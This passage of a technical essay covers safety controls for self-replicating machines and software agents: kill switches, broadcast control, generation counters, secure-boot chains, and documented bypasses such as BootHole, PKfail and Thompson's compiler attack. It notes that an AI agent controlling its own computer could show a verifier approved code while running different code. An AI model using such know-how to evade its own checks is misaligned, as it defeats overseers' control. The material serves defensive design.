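Yudkowsky gives 768 generations as the time a gene with a 3% advantage takes to spread. Self-copying machines would not have that many generations. He notes that they would soon run out of material, and that selection would then need a large part of the population to keep dying and making room. The solar system contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, so even one-atom machines would use them all up in fewer than 200 doublings.

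Drexler had reached a similar conclusion from the way machines are organised. Mechanical replicators are brittle compared with organisms. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he says building one that could evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay accepts that his conditions may be necessary for complex new structures but argues that harm can occur without them. In the reader's example, someone unwisely builds nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit shuts them off. If a mutation gives one nanobot offspring without a working circuit, those offspring never stop replicating, so a single step of selection is enough to cause harm.

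Price's equation also supports this comment. If the trait is the lack of a shut-off circuit, only machines with the trait reproduce once the ordinary machines have stopped, so fitness varies enormously and depends entirely on the trait. At one copy every 1,000 seconds, a single mutant's descendants match a stopped population of 2.8 × 10¹¹ after 38 doublings, or less than 11 hours. Brittleness doesn't prevent this, because a machine usually works well without its shut-off circuit.

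An earlier post to the newsgroup sci.nanotech, *Evolution and nanotech* (Ian, 1992), described machines that sit in a tank of plastic and make telephones, replacing themselves as they wear out. An "oncogenic" mutation makes one of them reproduce constantly instead of building telephones, and its descendants take over the tank. Ian's remedy was to throw the tank into a furnace, which would not be possible if the machines were inside a patient or loose in the environment. The group's moderator replied that people know enough to build both machines that evolve and machines that do not, and that building the kind that evolves would be "considered antisocial".

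Yudkowsky and the commenter are mostly answering different questions. Yudkowsky asked whether a population would develop complex adaptations, and argued convincingly that it would not. He did not conclude that replicators were safe, and his greatest fear about runaway nanotechnology was that it could consume the Earth without evolving further. The comment matters more to someone designing a control, because it identifies a single fault that would be enough to defeat the control.

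A signed description makes that fault rarer, because a mutation that removes the shut-off circuit from the plans can spread only through an unchecked copy. If the circuit's plans take up 1% of the description, about 1% of the 0.3 damaged descriptions calculated above would have damage in those plans, or 0.003 per expansion. The signature doesn't protect against construction errors, which could disable the circuit without changing the description.

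Tim Tyler, another commenter, doubted that people would keep using such protections. He argued that an encrypted genome is a competitive handicap because the machine must constantly decrypt it and cannot adapt to pathogens or a changing environment. Bacteria have no such constraint, and most cause no problems. He expected these disadvantages to lead eventually to nanodevices that evolve.

The time decryption takes is the weaker half of his argument. A machine that decrypts 100 megabytes per second would read a 125-megabyte description in just over a second, about 0.1% of a 1,000-second copying cycle. A rival without encryption would need around 1,000 generations to double its numbers relative to the encrypted machines. The lack of adaptability is more serious, and Freitas and Merkle concede this even though they take the opposing side. They expect evolvable hardware to develop capabilities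 faster than centrally planned machinery, and call this a temptation that designers must resist.

A reply to Tyler beneath the essay argues that the handicap exists only where replicators already compete. Bacteria spend much of their energy surviving attack because everything around them evolved too. Building fragile replicators could avoid starting that arms race, but only if nearly everyone did it. Freitas and Merkle list incentives proposed in the Foresight Guidelines. Developers who refused to comply would have poorer access to technology and markets, and those who complied could get cheaper insurance.

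A compromise would be to let the machines evolve but steer the process, for example by choosing what counts as fitness. Ellery and Eiben raise this possibility in *To evolve or not to evolve* but are sceptical of it. They think partial control is worse than none because it "offers an illusion of control where there is none".

### Controls spread through the machine

The shut-off circuit in the comment is dangerous because a machine that loses it can still reproduce. A control fails safe if losing it stops reproduction. Freitas and Merkle draw this lesson from Silcox's warning and recommend spreading the controls over many sites, so that an offspring built without them does not function. The Foresight Guidelines similarly suggest routing control signals throughout a device so that its subassemblies cannot work independently.

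Another comment beneath *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* suggests that decryption can serve the same purpose, because a machine with a corrupted decryption routine cannot read its instructions. If a parent mistakenly gives its offspring the decrypted text, the protection still holds, because the offspring will try to decrypt it again and get noise.

Spreading the controls makes the machine harder to design, repair and change. An engineer can no longer improve the arm without changing the controls. Someone also has to show that no small set of faults bypasses the controls, which becomes harder as the parts become more entangled.

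A genetic control in crops can be safe against one fault but not another. Freitas and Merkle describe tobacco plants with a gene that stops seeds from germinating and a second gene that suppresses the first. The plants reproduce normally by self-pollination, but when they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds cannot grow. Losing the suppressor is therefore safe, but a mutation that disables the first gene would leave a healthy plant with no control. Freitas and Merkle say that earlier "terminator" systems for crops had only limited success.

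### Instructions from outside

In a broadcast architecture, one central computer stores the plans and sends instructions to many constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends chemical instructions to up to ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. The constructors are smaller and simpler than machines that carry their own plans, and the operator can quickly redirect them to build something else. Freitas and Merkle call this design "inherently safe" because no constructor can work on its own.

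Every machine stops if the signal is lost, so the design fails safe against the most obvious fault. The rules for BattleBots, a televised competition between remote-controlled fighting robots, similarly require power to the motors and weapons to shut off within one second if the transmitter stops. In a replicator, loss of the signal also ends any line of machines that has inherited a construction error, although such errors can still spread from machine to machine while the broadcast continues.

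A faulty plan from the central computer is more dangerous than no plan at all, because every constructor builds from it at once, whereas a copying error in an ordinary replicator starts with one machine. Ellery and Eiben would let their lunar replicators receive messages but not transmit to one another, which would also prevent a faulty machine from instructing its neighbours.

The design also assumes that no constructor can record the broadcast and replay it. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, notes that no robot ever holds the full program, but also that a cheap single-board computer has a gigabyte of memory. That is enough for eight copies of the 125-megabyte program. A careful designer would give the constructors too little memory to store the whole program.

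The main drawback of broadcast control is that the machines need a permanent link to the transmitter. They can work only within its range, and an outage stops production everywhere. An interstellar probe could not use broadcast control, because a question to Earth and its answer would take years.

### Scarce supplies and central factories

No mutation can give a machine an element that its surroundings lack. Ellery and Eiben rely on this for two kill switches in their lunar design. The machines need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so Earth would ship them salt. Without it, they would lose silicones, clear glass and part of the chemistry that extracts metals from rock. The machines also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material, which a central mine near the lunar south pole would supply. Without the metals, they could not make tool steel, motor magnets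 or vacuum-tube cathodes.

A machine with a broken verifier and a corrupted description still needs tungsten, so this control does not depend on anything inside the machine that could fail or be left out of its offspring. It can be slow, however, because an operator has to notice the problem before cutting off the supply, and machines with a stockpile can keep reproducing until they use it up. Existing machines also keep working after the cutoff.

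Ellery and Eiben name two drawbacks. Supply hubs become bottlenecks as the population grows, and the switches are specific to one place, since withholding salt would not work on Mars. Freitas and Merkle prefer artificial "vitamins", which are parts or materials not found in any natural environment. These would work anywhere, as long as nobody else makes them.

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two small factories that can make the same products. One works from acetylene and cannot copy itself. The other assembles ready-made blocks and can easily copy itself, but only while someone supplies the blocks. The acetylene factory would be far more useful to a government that wanted its own nanotechnology, because it can build the block factory, while neither can build an acetylene factory. The post concludes that self-replication by itself is a nearly worthless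 measure of risk. Anyone assessing a supply control therefore needs to know how hard the supply would be to make elsewhere.

Central production removes self-replication. A factory builds every machine, inspects it before release, and can stop production. Ellery and Eiben discuss a version called EvoSphere, in which robot designs may recombine freely but only one centre can build robots from them. Shutting the centre ends reproduction, while the existing robots carry on. This arrangement fails safe with respect to growth, because a robot that loses all its controls still cannot multiply.

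Ellery and Eiben reject full centralisation as impractical because it gives up exponential growth. A single factory that builds two machines per generation would need about 800,000 generations to reach the 1.6 million machines that replicators reach in 13. A bigger factory would narrow the gap, but someone has to build it first. In his later proposals for molecular manufacturing, Drexler accepts this loss of exponential growth. The Foresight Institute compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

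Sitaker describes some compromises that keep part of the growth:

- **A manual step.** A person has to shovel in raw material, carry parts between machines or install a final fuse. If nobody acts, nothing more is built. The cost is labour, which grows with the number of machines.
- **Two types of machine.** Type A builds only type B, and type B builds only type A. Growth stops when an operator separates them or withholds one type's program or materials. Every site that needs growth must have both, and those are the sites where it could run away.
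- **Large machines.** If the smallest unit that can copy itself is the size of a robot instead of a cell, there are far fewer births. Sitaker estimates that this reduces the risk by a factor of about a quadrillion. It does not stop a machine that has already escaped control.

### A counter that runs out

A replicator far from any operator or supply line needs a limit that it carries with it. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery works out a design for the counter that he and Eiben had modelled on telomeres, the shortening ends of chromosomes. The machine's description sits in an array of magnetic memory cells, and a tail of blank cells leads into the array. The number of blank cells is the number of generations left. One generation proceeds as follows:

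1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter begins to count the offspring, normally two.
3. The parent builds blank hardware for the offspring, including a tail of the reduced length.
4. The parent copies the description into the new memory.

Ellery prefers removing a cell from the tail to changing a stored number because removal is more robust. The parent's tail has to shorten along with the offspring's, or the parent could keep producing new families forever. Reproduction ends when the tail is empty, so wear that destroys extra cells only makes the line end sooner. A parent that builds too long a tail would defeat the limit.

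The counter also reduces the number of unchecked copies by limiting how many machines are built. With 13 generations instead of 24, the final population is about 1.6 million. The expected number of machines with a broken verifier falls from 280 to 0.0016, or from 4,500 to 0.014 if offspring inherit the fault. However, the machines stop after 13 generations even if everything is going well, and somebody has to supply new ones.

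The weak point is the second counter. If it sticks, the parent never finishes its current generation and keeps building offspring without shortening its tail again. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and then divide without limit. The parallel is inexact because the offspring's tails would still shorten, so each line of descent would end. But there would be no limit on the number of offspring the parent could build, and if they inherited the stuck counter, the population would have no fixed limit either.

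A machine that builds one offspring per generation doesn't need the second counter. Ellery considers this version reliable but slower, since it takes 20 or 21 generations to reach 1.5 million machines, compared with 13 when each machine builds two offspring. That comparison ignores construction time. If a parent builds its offspring one after the other, 13 generations take 26 construction periods. The single-offspring version takes only 20 or 21, so it would be faster as well as safer unless the parent can build two machines at once.

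As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine and release it if the parent began a third offspring in one generation. The virus would overwrite the weights of the machine's neural networks. Setting all the weights to zero would cut the connections, but thin whiskers of metal sometimes grow on circuits and might restore them. Ellery therefore prefers weights that make each network output its own weights and do nothing useful.

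Unlike the shrinking tail, the virus does not fail safe, because a machine that has lost it or holds a damaged copy keeps reproducing. The virus's trigger also depends on counting offspring, so the fault that jams the second counter could disable the virus too. A separate sensor that detects each finished offspring would be a better trigger.

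## Putting the verifier where the machine cannot change it

The failure rates in the previous section apply only to verifiers that break by accident. A machine that edits its own code, or an outsider with access to the machine, can also disable a verifier on purpose. If a robot keeps its verifier in the same memory as its other programs, anyone who can write to that memory can remove the instruction that halts the robot after a mismatch.

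### Programs that check themselves

Software companies have tried to make such edits difficult with self-checksumming. While the program runs, it reads its own code from memory, computes a checksum, and compares it with a value the developer calculated in advance. An attacker can remove a single check fairly easily, so developers scatter many through the code. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes a network of overlapping checks, possibly hundreds of them, in which an attacker would have to disable nearly all of them at once. The program may also use the checksums in its ordinary calculations, so that tampering makes it fail much later with no obvious cause.

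Wurster and his co-authors defeated the whole network without having to find a single tester. Self-checksumming assumes that

D(x) = I(x),

where D(x) is what the program gets when it reads memory address x as data, and I(x) is what the processor fetches when it executes the instruction at x. Many processors handle these two kinds of access separately, under the control of the operating system. Someone who controls the operating system can keep an untouched copy of the program for reading and a modified copy for running. Every tester then computes the correct checksum, over code that never runs. A journal version by van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005), in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance*, extends the result to most general-purpose processors of the time.

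Other researchers replied within the year. The University of Wisconsin's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005) announced a paper that strengthens self-checksumming with self-modifying code. The program makes a small change to its own code and tests whether the change affects what it executes. If the processor reads one copy and runs another, the change has no effect, which reveals that there are two copies. But the test also runs on a computer the attacker controls, so the attacker can target it next.

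In general, the code a program reads may differ from the code that runs. An AI agent with full administrative rights over its own computer is in the same position as the attacker in the 2005 work. A robot that controls its own storage could likewise show the verifier an approved description and build from a different one.

Self-checks still catch accidental damage. Wurster and colleagues note that the alternatives rely on additional hardware or a trusted outside party to withstand deliberate changes.

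### A chain that starts in read-only code

Secure boot is the usual hardware solution. Each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next before running it, and the chain begins with a root of trust, a component that nothing else checks. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, designed an early version for the IBM PC, called AEGIS. Its root of trust is a small section of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC, together with a card of read-only memory that holds certificates and backup copies. The computer then starts as follows:

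1. The processor jumps to a fixed address in the trusted section. This section first runs an ordinary checksum over itself to catch memory faults.
2. The trusted section hashes the rest of the BIOS and checks the hash against a stored signature. If they match, it hands over control.
3. The BIOS checks the program on each expansion card, such as a graphics card, before running it.
4. The BIOS finds the start-up disk and checks its boot block, a short program that loads the operating system.
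5. The boot block checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it. Some systems have a second boot block in between, which the first one checks.

Arbaugh and his co-authors estimated that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to start-up on a 90 MHz processor. The checks in AEGIS stop at the kernel, but the method could be extended to applications. In a replicator, the kernel would check the construction program, which would check the description.

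The public key, or at least its hash, has to be in read-only memory as well. Otherwise an attacker could replace it with their own key and sign anything. The signatures can be stored in ordinary memory, because altering a signature only makes the check fail.

Most PCs now use a standard called UEFI Secure Boot. Their firmware, the software built into the circuit board, keeps one list of approved certificates and hashes and another of forbidden ones. It starts a program only if the first list covers it and the second does not. On Linux computers, the firmware usually checks a small loader called a shim, which Microsoft has signed. The shim then checks GRUB 2, a larger loader, against the Linux distributor's own certificate, and GRUB 2 checks the kernel. This lets distributors update their software without asking Microsoft for a new signature each time, as ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining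 Secure Boot* (2026) explains.

### What the chain guarantees

Write Lᵢ for the code at stage i and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁) for the result of stage i's check on the next stage. In the ideal version of AEGIS, the integrity I of each stage follows the rule

I₀ = True

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁),

where ∧ means "and". On a PC, stage 1 has to check several expansion cards, and all of them must pass.

This rule lets us prove by induction that the signer approved every stage that runs, exactly as it was loaded. This is true of stage 0 by assumption, because the designer put the code there and nobody can change it. Now suppose the signer approved stage i as loaded. Stage i checks the signature on stage i+1 and stops if the signature is invalid. Only the signer can make a valid signature, so if stage i+1 runs, the signer approved it too.

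The proof needs four premises, not all of which are visible in the formula:

- Stage 0 works correctly, and nobody can change it or start the machine without it.
- Every approved stage carries out its own check correctly, whatever data it encounters.
- Only the signer can use the private key.
- The code that runs is the code that the previous stage checked.

If one of these premises fails at any stage, the proof does not cover the later stages. Even if they all hold, the proof covers only the moment of loading. A program that has been running for a month may have changed in memory since then. The proof also does not show that the approved version is the latest or that approving it was wise.

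### Mistakes in the first stage

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Apple's A12, A13, S4 and S5 chips. An attacker with a USB connection to the device can use the flaw to start unsigned software. It combines a fault in the USB controller with a configuration error, according to Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026). The affected phones run from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). A similar flaw published in 2019, checkm8, affected the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X.

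No software update can repair either flaw, because nobody can rewrite the code. Paradigm Shift says that moving to newer hardware is the most effective remedy. That would be much harder with replicators, since every machine in the population would have the same faulty code and would build it into its offspring.

It is better to keep the read-only first stage very small than to make it rewritable. If it were rewritable, something would have to check each update, and that component would become the new root of trust. The first stage needs to load a program, hash it and check a signature. The Apple flaw was in USB message handling, which a simpler first stage could leave to later code.

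PC firmware is rewritable and far larger. In 2026 researchers from Anthropic and Google found a critical flaw in EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers base their firmware on. The Albanian report *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit* explains that the flaw is in the part that starts a computer from a network, and that an attacker can exploit it before Secure Boot has checked any part of the operating system. Computers that start only from their own disks are not exposed.

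The researchers had planned to disclose the flaw in January 2027, once manufacturers had prepared updates. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, the firmware company AMI published a proposed fix months early, which gave attackers a description of the flaw. TechRadar knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but expected many servers to go months without a repair.

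### Approved programs with bugs

In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2. GRUB 2 reads its settings from an unsigned file, and a malformed file could make it run an attacker's code. Every signature in the chain was valid and the shim had checked GRUB 2 correctly, but GRUB 2 did not behave as the signer expected.

BlackLotus, malicious software discovered in 2023, exploited a flaw in the Windows boot manager. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2022, but old copies of the boot manager still had valid signatures, so the attackers could install one. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* relays reports that a later program, BlackX, used the same flaw on computers with Microsoft's fixes installed. Besides installing the fixes, administrators had to withdraw approval from the old certificate by hand, and few did.

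If a replicator's signer discovers a dangerous mistake in version 1 of a design, the signer can sign a corrected version 2, but a verifier that has only the public key will keep accepting version 1. The fix therefore does not protect anyone from the old version until that version's approval ends.

Old approvals are also easy to lose track of. In February 2026 ESET reported 11 shims, all at version 0.9 or below, that Microsoft had signed years earlier and that most PCs still accepted. The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026) lists their sources, which include Red Hat, Oracle, a disk-wiping tool, and Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. An attacker with administrative control of a computer could copy one of these shims onto it, even if the owner had never used the product it came from. Some shims lacked newer protections,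 so they did not check lists of forbidden software that a current shim would enforce. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* quotes Martin Smolár of ESET as saying that "no new vulnerability is needed to bypass UEFI Secure Boot".

Each of the 11 shims also accepts other programs, from fewer than ten to almost a hundred. An attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. If each of k approved programs independently has a usable flaw with probability p, the probability that at least one does is

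1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, this gives about 10% for ten programs and 63% for a hundred. The real programs are not independent, since many are versions of GRUB 2, but the number of approvals still matters. In the TechSpot article, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, called the shims "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model" because so many signed programs are poorly tracked. His criticism applies less to a replicator with one signer and one approved design, as long as the signer keeps it that way.

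### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Several recent failures involved approved programs that could alter the verifier. CERT/CC, a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes one in *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025). Firmware tools from the computer maker DT Research wrote to a memory address that they read from a stored setting, so an attacker who changed the setting could disable the signature check. DT Research intended the tools only for its own computers, whose firmware locks the setting. But Microsoft had signed the tools, so they could also run on other manufacturers' computers, some of which left the setting unlocked. A signer who approves a replicator's design for one environment could make the same mistake, unless the verifier also checks which machines the approval covers.

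In other cases the dangerous program was the UEFI shell, a command line for diagnosing a computer before its operating system starts. Its commands can change memory, which is useful to both technicians and attackers. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists 12 vulnerable programs, 11 of them shells. Some manufacturers also build a shell into the firmware and try to block it while Secure Boot is on. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) reports that an attacker who could add start-up entries could bypass the block.

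The table gives the time from the first report to the public notice.

| Failure | Affected products | Reported | Made public | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT Research tools | Computers that accept Microsoft's third-party certificate and leave the setting open | 26 February 2025 | 10 June 2025 | 104 | CERT/CC |
| 11 old shims | Computers that accept Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate | 16 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 113 | ESET |
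| Vendor-signed programs | Computers that accept certificates from the vendors concerned, including Acer, ASUS and Gigabyte | 17 March 2026 | 18 June 2026 | 93 | CERT/CC |
| Shell inside the firmware | AMI and Gigabyte firmware, some products with Insyde firmware, Cisco UCS servers | 8 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 153 | CERT/CC |

Three to five months is a minimum for the repair, because each owner still has to install it. Microsoft revoked the 11 shims on the day of the public notice, but the vendor-signed programs had yet to be revoked. Gigabyte planned to release its update for the built-in shell by 14 July 2026, about 97 days after hearing of the problem. CERT/CC still listed the status of 16 of the 22 companies in the notice as unknown on the day of publication.

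A replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would go through almost 9,000 cycles in 100 days.

### A test key in finished products

In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed the PKfail vulnerability. AMI had supplied manufacturers with firmware that contained a test key, in a certificate labelled as not to be trusted. The manufacturers were supposed to replace it with their own keys, but hundreds of computer models went on sale with the test key still in place, and the private half of that key had leaked online.

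The key was the platform key, whose holder can authorise changes to the lists of approved and forbidden software, so anyone with the leaked half could have their own software approved on those computers. The verifier would still work as designed, so tests with correctly signed software would not reveal the problem. A manufacturer can catch this mistake by signing a harmless program with every key it has used in development and checking that a finished machine rejects every signed copy.

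### Changes between the check and the use

Even if a verifier correctly approves a program, the machine may run something else if the program changes after the check. In 2019 Peter Bosch and Trammell Hudson demonstrated this against Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking a PC's firmware at power-on. The processor checked the firmware and later fetched part of it again from the same memory chip. Someone with equipment attached to that chip could supply the approved code for the check and different code afterwards.

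The usual remedy is to copy the program into memory that only the verifier can write to, check that copy, and run the same copy. The verifier must make the copy before checking, because if it checks the original first, the program could still change between the check and the copy.

Two checks can also use different data from the same file, even if the file never changes. A signed UEFI program records the length of its signature in two places. In the old shims that ESET examined, the signature check used one of these values and the check for forbidden certificates used the other. An attacker could alter the second value so that that check examined meaningless data. This is another form of the mismatch between D(x) and I(x). A safer verifier reads the file once and uses the result of that reading for every check.

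The gap between checking and use is especially long in a replicator, because construction takes time. If a machine checks its description at the start of a 1,000-second build and then reads instructions from ordinary storage as it needs them, anything with write access to that storage has about a quarter of an hour to change them. A machine may also lack enough protected memory to hold the whole description.

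A hash tree solves both problems. Ralph Merkle, the co-author of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, invented it in the 1970s. The signer divides the description into blocks, hashes each block, and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which they sign. To check one block against the signed hash, the machine needs only that block and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. A 125-megabyte description makes about 30,500 blocks of 4,096 bytes, so the tree has 15 levels. With 32-byte hashes, each check needs 480 extra bytes. The constructor can check every block in protected memory immediately before using it. The same method lets a large AI program check parts of its learned weights as it loads them, instead of hashing the whole set each time.

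### Checking at the motor instead of the processor

Most of these failures let unapproved code run on the main processor. On a PC, running that code is already the harm, but a physical replicator does no harm until it moves or builds something, so the designer can add another check at that point.

In a machine that gates code, the verifier decides which programs the controller may run, and the controller connects directly to the motors of the arm or fabricator. In a machine that gates the actuator, a separate chip between the controller and the motors passes on only commands that belong to a signed description.

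An attacker might take over the controller through a bug in an approved program, an old approved version of its software, or a change in memory after the check. If the machine gates only code, the attacker then controls the arm. With a gate at the actuator, the chip discards any command from the controller that falls outside the signed description. The attacker still needs a flaw in the chip, an approved description that is itself harmful, a stolen signing key, or physical access to the wiring. The chip can be much simpler than the controller, with fewer places for bugs, because it doesn't have to plan movements, read sensors or communicate with anyone.

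The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the difference through accidents rather than attacks. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that blocked the beam in unsafe settings. The Therac-25 relied on software for most of this protection, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but caused no overdoses.

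The chip has to check the commands sent to the arm. If it only turned on the arm's power after a successful check of the description, a hijacked controller could present an approved description, wait for the power, and then send other commands. A hash tree lets the chip check the commands block by block. The chip also has to enforce their order, because approved steps in a different sequence could build something else.

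The method limits flexibility because the signer cannot approve every movement in advance when an arm responds to its sensors. The signer can instead approve a planned path and let the controller correct it by up to a fixed distance. A hijacked controller could still misuse that margin, for example by placing parts of the offspring's verifier slightly out of position. The designer also has to gate every motor strong enough to alter the machine. Otherwise, a robot with a guarded fabricator and an unguarded gripper could use the gripper to bypass the chip with a wire.

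A software agent needs processor time, storage and permission to start another process, and the computer that hosts it can check a signature before granting these. The agent could then write any new version of itself but could not start it as a separate program without a valid signature. This check is weaker than one at a motor, because the running process can change its behaviour without starting another, for instance by reading new instructions from a text file. The host would also have to control the agent's access to files, networks and accounts.

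### Questions to ask about a verifier

- **What can write to it?** Include the public key, the settings it reads, and the wire that carries its decision. The DT Research tools needed to change only a single address in memory. If the machine's own controller can write to any of these, the verifier protects only against accidents.
- **What runs before it?** Earlier code can change the verifier or control what it reads. The designer should be able to list everything that runs between power-on and the first check, and every message from outside that this code handles.
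- **What happens when it fails?** Arbaugh and colleagues distinguish between continuing with a warning, refusing to run, and recovering an approved copy from a trusted source. They chose recovery for AEGIS, since an attacker could shut down important network equipment just by damaging a file. In most replicators refusal is the better default, because one machine stops and others can replace it. If the machine does recover a copy, it must check that copy as well. The same question applies when the verifier itself loses power or breaks, and the motors should then stay off.

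## Making sure a parent builds an honest verifier

In a replicator, the parent builds the offspring's verifier. Suppose an attacker alters one parent so that it follows the description exactly except for the verifier, which it builds to accept anything. The description and its signature are intact, so every check on them passes. An accidental fault in a verifier usually disappears in the next generation, but an attacker can make the flaw recur in every generation.

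### A flaw that leaves no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known account of such an attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). It concerns a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the executable code a computer runs. Thompson begins with a harmless example. The C compiler is itself written in C, so engineers build each new version with the previous one. Suppose they want it to accept \v as a symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v correctly. Every later compiler still has the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

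Thompson's attack uses the same property. He added to the compiler code that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a second password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both pieces from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another corrupted compiler.

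The inserted code must contain a complete copy of itself to be able to insert itself again. Thompson did this with a self-reproducing program that uses its own text twice, as von Neumann's machine does. A replicator corrupted this way would carry a second, hidden description outside the signed one.

A small example in the programming language Lisp shows how hard such a flaw can be to detect. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) takes the example from earlier work by Goerigk. The corrupted compiler stores the clean compiler's full source code. When given exactly that text, it compiles a stored, corrupted version instead. It translates a factorial program into the same code as the clean compiler does, so ordinary tests would not show a difference.

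This corrupted compiler stops recognising the clean source as soon as someone edits it. Real compilers change often, so an attacker needs a looser pattern, which is more likely to misfire. The signature makes the attacker's job easier in this respect, because a signed description never changes and an exact comparison would work for as long as the design stays in use.

Testing the offspring's verifier may not help either. Thompson's login program still accepted the right passwords and rejected nearly all wrong ones. A corrupted verifier could likewise work correctly except when it receives one secret 128-bit value, which a tester trying random values would practically never find.

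Thompson planted such a compiler on colleagues. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made it grow by one byte with each recompilation. The users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part, but Thompson is not sure they ever understood what it was.

A program that copies its own executable file is less exposed, because the signature can cover the code that runs. The danger arises when a machine has to compile a description or build from it.

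### Building the compiler twice

The main reply to Thompson is diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer suggested it in a few sentences in 1998, and David A. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and then in his dissertation.

Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from source s. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, s its published source, and T an independent compiler. In the simplest case, s is also the source of the compiler that produced A. The test has three steps:

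1. Compile the source with the independent compiler: B = c(s, T).
2. Compile the same source again with the result: C = c(s, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B will normally differ, because T generates code in its own way. But B comes from the source s, so it should behave as s prescribes, including in the code it generates for any program. C is therefore what a clean compiler with source s produces when it compiles s. If A came from a clean compiler, A and C are identical. If a corrupted compiler inserted something into A, C lacks it and the two don't match. When A's parent had a different source, the tester compiles the parent's source in the first step and A's source in the second.

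The test rests on these assumptions:

- **The independent compiler does not have the same flaw.** T has to translate s correctly. It may be slow, lack features, or even contain malicious code, provided that none of this affects the test.
- **The tester controls the process.** This covers the computer, the comparison program, and the copies of A and s. A corrupted operating system could supply a clean copy of A for the comparison and run another, much as Wurster and his co-authors did to self-checking programs. Wheeler recommends reading A directly from storage with the suspect system shut down.
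- **The compiler is deterministic.** Given the same input, the compiler that s describes must always produce the same output. Wheeler's formal proofs need this assumption only to show that a clean compiler will pass. Without it, a clean compiler may fail the test, but a match is still good evidence.

Under these assumptions, a match proves that A corresponds to its source and contains nothing hidden, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. In 2016, for example, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a reporting function to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that double-compiling would not usually detect this. A mismatch proves only that A does not correspond to its source or that one of the assumptions is false, and the cause may be innocent.

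When Wheeler applied the test to the corrupted Lisp compiler, the comparison failed, and the differences pointed to the login program. He also applied the test to version 3.0.4 of GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux, using an Intel compiler as T. He chose this old version because the Intel compiler could not easily compile three newer ones.

Wheeler's first comparisons with GCC failed for innocent reasons. The finished compiler contained the name of the directory in which he had built it, so both builds had to use the same directory name. Contrary to its documentation, GCC's build process also reused one library instead of recompiling it, which left code from two compilers in the result. After Wheeler corrected this, all the files matched, including a main program of 6.2 million bytes.

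An attacker can defeat the test by planting the same flaw in both compilers. This is hard because the defender can choose T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one that nobody else has seen. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building an entire operating system from source, got identical results on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler regards this as limited evidence because the three systems share many components.

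A match also covers only one version. Wheeler describes an attacker who puts the flaw into the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If someone uses version 2 to build version 3, version 3 is corrupted even though its source is clean. He recommends testing each release before anyone compiles with it. A signer of replicator designs has the same problem when machines of an old model build the first machines of a new one.

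The main reason not to use the independent compiler for everything is that everything would then depend on that one compiler, whereas with double-compiling an attacker has to corrupt two. The independent compiler may also be too slow or too limited.

### Reproducible builds

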